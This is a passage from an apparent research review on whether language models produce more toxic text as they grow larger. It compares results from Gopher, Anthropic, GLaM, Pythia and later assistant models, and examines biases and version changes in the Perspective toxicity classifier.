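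The team drew 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic prompts at random and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each, using nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. They scored the continuations with an open-source detector instead of Perspective. The two tools' scores on the prompts were strongly correlated (0.83), but the tools could still disagree about individual texts.

Without the assistant conversation, the average toxicity of Anthropic's models rose with every increase in size up to 52B, after both toxic and non-toxic prompts. The result for toxic prompts agrees with Gopher's, but the Gopher figures show no overall rise after non-toxic prompts. The two experiments used different training data, continuation lengths and toxicity detectors, any of which might explain the discrepancy.

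For the assistant version, Askell and colleagues put 14 sample conversations, about 4,600 words, before each RTP prompt. The assistant in them is polite, helpful and accurate, but never has to refuse a harmful request. They then placed the prompt inside one more exchange, in which a user asks for help completing the sentence with "something non-toxic" and the assistant agrees. The experiment can't separate the effect of the sample conversations from that of this direct request.

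The assistant version reduced average toxicity after both kinds of prompt. After toxic prompts, the reduction grew with model size and became large only at about 12 billion parameters. In the smaller models, the assistant version raised expected maximum toxicity after toxic prompts, so a researcher who tested only small models might conclude that it doesn't work.

The team got similar results from context distillation, which trains a model to give the same next-token probabilities without the sample conversations as with them. The model then doesn't have to process thousands of words before every reply.

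Anyone repeating the experiment would need to control where the generated text ends, because the models tended to finish the sentence and then write the user's next message, usually a cheerful thank-you. These messages lowered the toxicity scores by more than the assistant prompt did, so Askell and colleagues blocked the tokens that begin a new turn. The Gopher team cut each reply where the next user message began.

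Base models respond to toxic prompts with more toxic text as they get larger. The two experiments make it fairly safe to say that this trend doesn't carry over to the same models with an assistant prompt. But both teams changed the request as well as the tone, so the polite example conversations may not fully explain the difference.

### Whether recognising and producing toxic text are one ability

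Larger Gopher models are better at recognising toxic text, and they also produce more of it after toxic prompts. DeepMind left toxic text in the training data partly to help toxicity classifiers. Rae and colleagues favour dealing with toxicity after the main training, separately for each use.

Longpre and colleagues tested the effect of removing toxic text at a fixed model size. They scored C4 documents with Perspective, removed those above a threshold and trained a 1.5B model on the rest. The thresholds ranged from 0.95, which kept 98% of the data, to 0.3, which kept 61%. Models trained on heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising it, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. Removing the least toxic documents instead gave the best recognition on every test set. This filter also shrank the training set, so the loss of data alone can't explain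 why ordinary filtering harms recognition.

However, the two abilities don't always change together. Longpre and colleagues also trained models on the Pile, a mixture of 22 text sources, leaving out one kind of source at a time.

| Source removed | Change in recognition | Change in toxic generation |
|---|---|---|
| Books | −1.3% | −6.2% |
| OpenWeb (pages linked on Reddit) | −1.5% | −5.2% |
| Common Crawl (general web pages) | −1.9% | −2.1% |
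| Wikipedia | −0.4% | +4.2% |

Removing Common Crawl harmed recognition the most but reduced toxic generation only a third as much as removing books did. Without Wikipedia, toxic generation rose and recognition fell slightly. If recognizing and generating toxic text were a single ability, the two columns should rise and fall together. The changes in recognition are small, and each row comes from a single trained model, so the exact order may be partly due to chance.

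*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a model can get better at detecting toxic text while also writing more of it. The researchers trained models of about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the data, and they trained two models for each mixture. The more 4chan text a model had seen, the better it detected toxicity. Until 4chan text reached 20% of the data, adding more also made the model's writing more toxic if nothing was done to prevent it.

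Li and colleagues then applied several methods to make the models less toxic. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, and DPO trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Steering leaves the parameters unchanged and shifts the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity as the model generates text. The table gives Perspective scores, from 0 to 100, for continuations of RTP prompts.

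| Treatment | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan text was much more toxic than the other, but with any of the treatments it was less toxic. Li and colleagues suggest that training on more toxic text makes a model represent toxicity more distinctly from other things, which makes it easier to suppress. In support of this, they found that simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity identified toxic text more accurately in a model trained with 4chan text.

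Models therefore seem to use the same knowledge to recognize toxic text and to produce it, but a model can keep that knowledge without producing such text. Dialogue-Prompted Gopher fits this account, since its prompt changed its output but not its parameters. In Li and colleagues' steering tests, the benefit of training on toxic text was greatest at about 10% 4chan text and shrank beyond that. Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the model trained with 4chan text.

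## Checking the result: the scoring tool and later model families

### Errors in the scores

The Gopher results on generated text all depend on one classifier, Perspective. It was trained on comments from online discussions, and it tends to treat words that are common in abuse as signs of abuse in any context. In Jigsaw's own early tests, as Hartmann and colleagues recount, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Perspective also overrates the toxicity of reclaimed slurs, replies that argue against hate, and African-American English, and it misses hostility that takes background knowledge to recognise.

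The score can also differ from the actual probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw adjusted the scale to a test set in which half the texts were toxic. At best, a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of toxicity in a sample with that same proportion. If only 8% of the texts in a sample are toxic, the same score means a chance of about 26%. This affects absolute levels of toxicity more than comparisons between model sizes.

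Welbl and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with human ratings. They showed raters RTP prompts with continuations from eight versions of their 1.4B model, seven of which they had made less toxic in various ways. The team took 300 continuations from each version, oversampling high-scoring ones to have enough to judge, and reweighted the results to correct for this. At least three people judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. The raters agreed only moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so human ratings are a noisy standard too.

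On average, the raters also found the versions that Perspective scored as more toxic to be more toxic. For the unmodified model, they were more likely to call a text toxic when its score was higher. But after strong detoxification, most of the texts that Perspective rated as probably toxic were false alarms. Of the texts scoring above 0.5 from the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30% contained the word "gay".

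A test with tweets as prompts shows the dialect problem. The unmodified model had a toxicity probability of 0.72 after tweets in African-American English and 0.59 after tweets in white-aligned English. Human raters gave the two sets of continuations nearly the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10, though 100 samples per set may be too few to reveal a small difference.

This evidence is fairly reassuring about Gopher's results. Its base models resemble Welbl and colleagues' unmodified model, for which Perspective worked best, and Gopher's main finding is based on averages. But all eight versions tested were the same size, so we can't tell from this test whether Perspective's errors grow with model size.

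Perspective's scoring errors could explain part of the rise in toxicity with model size. For example, Perspective might wrongly score a prompt as toxic because it mentions gay people, even harmlessly. A small model's continuation soon drifts off the subject, while a large model's stays on it and mentions gay people again, which raises its score. Toxicity would then seem to rise with size after "toxic" prompts even if neither the prompts nor the continuations contained insults. Most of the trend probably has another cause, since many toxic prompts contain real insults or swearing, but nobody has measured how much comes from these errors. Researchers could measure it by leaving out prompts that name identity groups, or by having people rate continuations from every model size.

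Askell and colleagues used a different detector and also found that average toxicity rose with size in their base models, which slightly supports the Gopher result. But that detector was trained on comments that Jigsaw had collected and labelled, so it may share some of Perspective's errors. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* compares Perspective with a less closely related tool, Llama Guard, which Meta built to detect unsafe content. Across texts from many models, the two tools' scores had a correlation of 0.78.

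### The same prompts, scored again

Jigsaw had retrained Perspective without announcing it. To see how much this mattered, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used the tool to rescore the RTP texts in February 2023 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The published scores dated from 2020 or earlier.

| | Published scores | Scores in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
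| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Mean prompt score | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring below 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46%, calculated from the paper's own counts (the paper reports 49%). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

Such changes distort comparisons between papers the most. HELM, a Stanford benchmark, had scored each model's texts when it added the model. The benchmark was only about six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts all at once, yet OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place out of 37, where first place is the least toxic.

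The toxicity figures for GPT-2's training data and for MassiveText, Gopher's training data, may come from different versions of Perspective, since the first dates from 2020 and the second from 2021. But the sevenfold gap between them is much larger than the roughly twofold change in the count of toxic prompts, so most of the gap is probably real.

Outdated prompt scores can also distort the results. Many researchers score new continuations with the current tool but group the prompts by their published 2020 scores. Pozzobon and colleagues note that tests of Google's PaLM models did this. When they rescored only the continuations from older models, every model looked less toxic. Rescoring the prompts as well raised the figures again, especially for toxic prompts, presumably because only the harshest prompts still counted as toxic.

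Under the 2023 scores, about half of the toxic prompts in the Gopher analysis would move into the non-toxic group and make up roughly one in nine of its prompts. Toxicity might then also rise slightly with model size after prompts labeled non-toxic. The strength of the effect would change, but the comparison between models would still be fair because all six continued the same prompts.

That holds only if DeepMind scored all six models with the same version of the tool. Retraining the tool can also affect some kinds of text more than others. Pozzobon and colleagues found that one detoxification method looked worse relative to the rest than it had before, and another looked better. Texts from six models trained on the same data are probably more alike than texts from different detoxification methods, so I expect their relative scores to change less, but only rescoring the texts could confirm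 it.

### The end of Perspective

Outsiders can't do that rescoring because DeepMind did not release the Gopher models' weights (their trained parameters) with the paper, and no public copy of the 1.65 million generated texts appears to exist. If DeepMind kept the texts, it can still run them through the current version of Perspective until the service closes at the end of the year. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access and larger quotas in February, and it won't help users move to another tool.

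Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. They object more broadly that the field let one company's tool define toxicity. Some researchers used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models, so the filter removed text that Perspective wrongly rated toxic, and the grading couldn't reveal the loss. Gopher avoids this problem because DeepMind didn't filter MassiveText for toxicity. However, Perspective was used both to select the RTP sentences and to grade what the models wrote.

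Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets with Perspective between May and August 2026 to preserve a record of its scores, and released the results for 5.9 million texts. The release includes RTP, so researchers can regroup its prompts by scores from a late version of the tool. None of the datasets contains Gopher's continuations, and the archive can't be used to score new text. But anyone choosing a replacement classifier can check how closely it reproduces Perspective's scores on the same texts.

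Hartmann and colleagues recommend using human labels where possible, or an open classifier whose version researchers can record. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and has some of the same biases. Researchers who repeat the Gopher measurement in 2027 will therefore be able to test the trend but not reproduce the original numbers.

### Other families of base models

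Later tests on base models don't all agree with Gopher.

| Family | Sizes | Continuations per prompt | Maximum length | Average toxicity as size increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 44M to 280B | 25 | 100 tokens | Rises after toxic prompts, level from about 7.1B |
| Anthropic's models | 13M to 52B | 25 | 20 tokens | Rises throughout |
| GLaM | 130M to 1.2T | 25 | 100 tokens | Roughly constant |
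| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 10 | 512 tokens | Rises, level from about 2.8B |

*GLaM* is the clearest counterexample. Google closely followed the Gopher procedure and trained its models on one dataset. Toxicity was "fairly consistent across model sizes", except in one small model. Expected maximum toxicity showed no dependence on size either. The results appear only in charts, so a small rise could be hard to see.

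GLaM's largest model is a mixture of experts, with 1.2 trillion parameters but only about 97 billion used for any one token. This design can't explain the flat result, because the family also has ordinary models from 130 million to 137 billion parameters, which covers most of Gopher's range. GLaM's sampling was different from Gopher's. Its models chose each token from the 40 most probable, however improbable some of those were, and an empty continuation counted as zero toxicity. The training data also differed, with social media conversations making up 28% of GLaM's mixture. Any of these differences could matter, and no experiment has separated their effects.

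EleutherAI's Pythia models, which share their training data and most of their settings, support the Gopher result. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* measured their average toxicity on English prompts of about 400 tokens, far longer than those in RTP. Models of 1 billion parameters or more scored at least 0.3 standard deviations higher than the 70M model. This effect is modest. If the scores followed bell curves, a random text from a larger model would score higher than one from the smallest about 58% of the time. Between 2.8B and 12B, scores differed by at most 0.1 standard deviations.

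The two levelling-off points are compatible. The Gopher family has no model between 1.4B and 7.1B, so its curve may already have flattened at 3B. One weakness of the Pythia test is that some of its English prompts came from the Pile, the collection on which EleutherAI trained Pythia. Larger models memorise more of their training data, so they may sometimes have reproduced the toxic text that followed a prompt in its original document.

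*PolygloToxicityPrompts* summarises the published results for two other model families. Meta found that toxicity increased with size in its LLaMA models, the smallest of which has about 7 billion parameters. That rise begins at about the size where Gopher's ends, which is evidence that toxicity does not generally stop rising at 7.1B. The paper on Chinchilla, a 70B DeepMind model, found that larger models are not necessarily more toxic.

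### Why the trend disappears between families

Across all the base models in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, the correlation between size and toxicity was only 0.015, so size accounted for about 0.02% of the variation in scores. Toxicity could still rise with size within each model family.

| Size | Family trained on rougher text | Family trained on cleaner text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1B | 0.19 | no model |
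| 1B | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 10B | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 100B | no model | 0.17 |

In both families, average toxicity rises by 0.03 with every tenfold increase in model size. But across all six models, the correlation between toxicity and the logarithm of size is exactly zero, because the family with the larger models had cleaner training data. Real model families also differ in their filters, languages and training methods.

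Two other things push the correlation towards zero. First, the calculation must have used individual texts rather than one average per model, because a correlation as small as 0.015 can be statistically significant, as this one was, only with tens of thousands of data points. Texts from a single model vary enormously in toxicity, and even two equally large groups of texts whose averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations would give a correlation of only about 0.15. Second, many of the base models were larger than the size at which Pythia levels off, and beyond that size more parameters make little difference.

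The low correlation therefore doesn't refute the Gopher result, but it means that someone choosing between models from different developers can learn almost nothing about their toxicity from parameter counts.

### Models trained as assistants

Size predicts toxicity even less well in models trained to follow instructions or to give answers that people prefer. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* compared models from 7B to 70B parameters in two such families. In Llama 2-Chat, toxicity fell and then rose with size, while in Tulu 2 it rose and then fell. The 70B models differed from the smaller ones by less than 0.15 standard deviations in every case.

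The results for BLOOMZ, a multilingual family trained to follow instructions, look more like Gopher's. In the languages with the most training data, its average toxicity was 0.142 at 560M, 0.176 at 1.1B, 0.173 at 3B and 0.182 at 7.1B. But the smallest model's answers averaged only 96 characters and were often poor, which may explain its low score.

The 2026 measurements are more informative about training than about size. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) compared base models with assistant versions of the same size. After toxic prompts, toxicity probability fell from 99% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 99.5% to 79% for Mistral 7B. After non-toxic prompts, it fell from about 20% to below 5% for both. They describe toxicity probability as an average score, but it can't be one because it exceeds the models' expected maximum toxicity.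 No difference between sizes in the Gopher table is nearly as large as these drops.

Assistants still produce toxic text when the prompts are hostile enough. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* used prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about minority groups. It classed 34% of responses from Llama 3.2 3B as toxic and 40% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. The difference could be due to size, but the two Llama models come from different releases, and the figure for a 7B Qwen model was 37%.

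Later training can also undo part of the improvement. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, studied assistant models of 1.5B to 14B parameters and versions of them trained further in step-by-step reasoning. They gave the models about 1,200 toxic RTP prompts with either a neutral instruction or one forbidding toxic content, and scored only the final answers. The figures are Perspective toxicity scores from 0 to 100.

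| Training | Neutral instruction | Toxic content forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant training only | 17.7 | 13.5 |
| Further training on written-out reasoning | 41.9 | 40.9 |
| Further training with rewards for good reasoning | 31.4 | 20.9 |
| Further training on a stronger model's reasoning | 20.3 | 13.8 |

Each row is an average over several models, and the three kinds of further training involved different models, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. In models trained on written-out reasoning, even an explicit ban on toxic content barely lowered the score. Kini and colleagues lacked the computing power to test 70B models, and none of these three 2026 papers compares a full range of sizes with the same assistant training. It is therefore still unclear whether size matters when that training is held constant, but its effect would have to be large to match that of the training.
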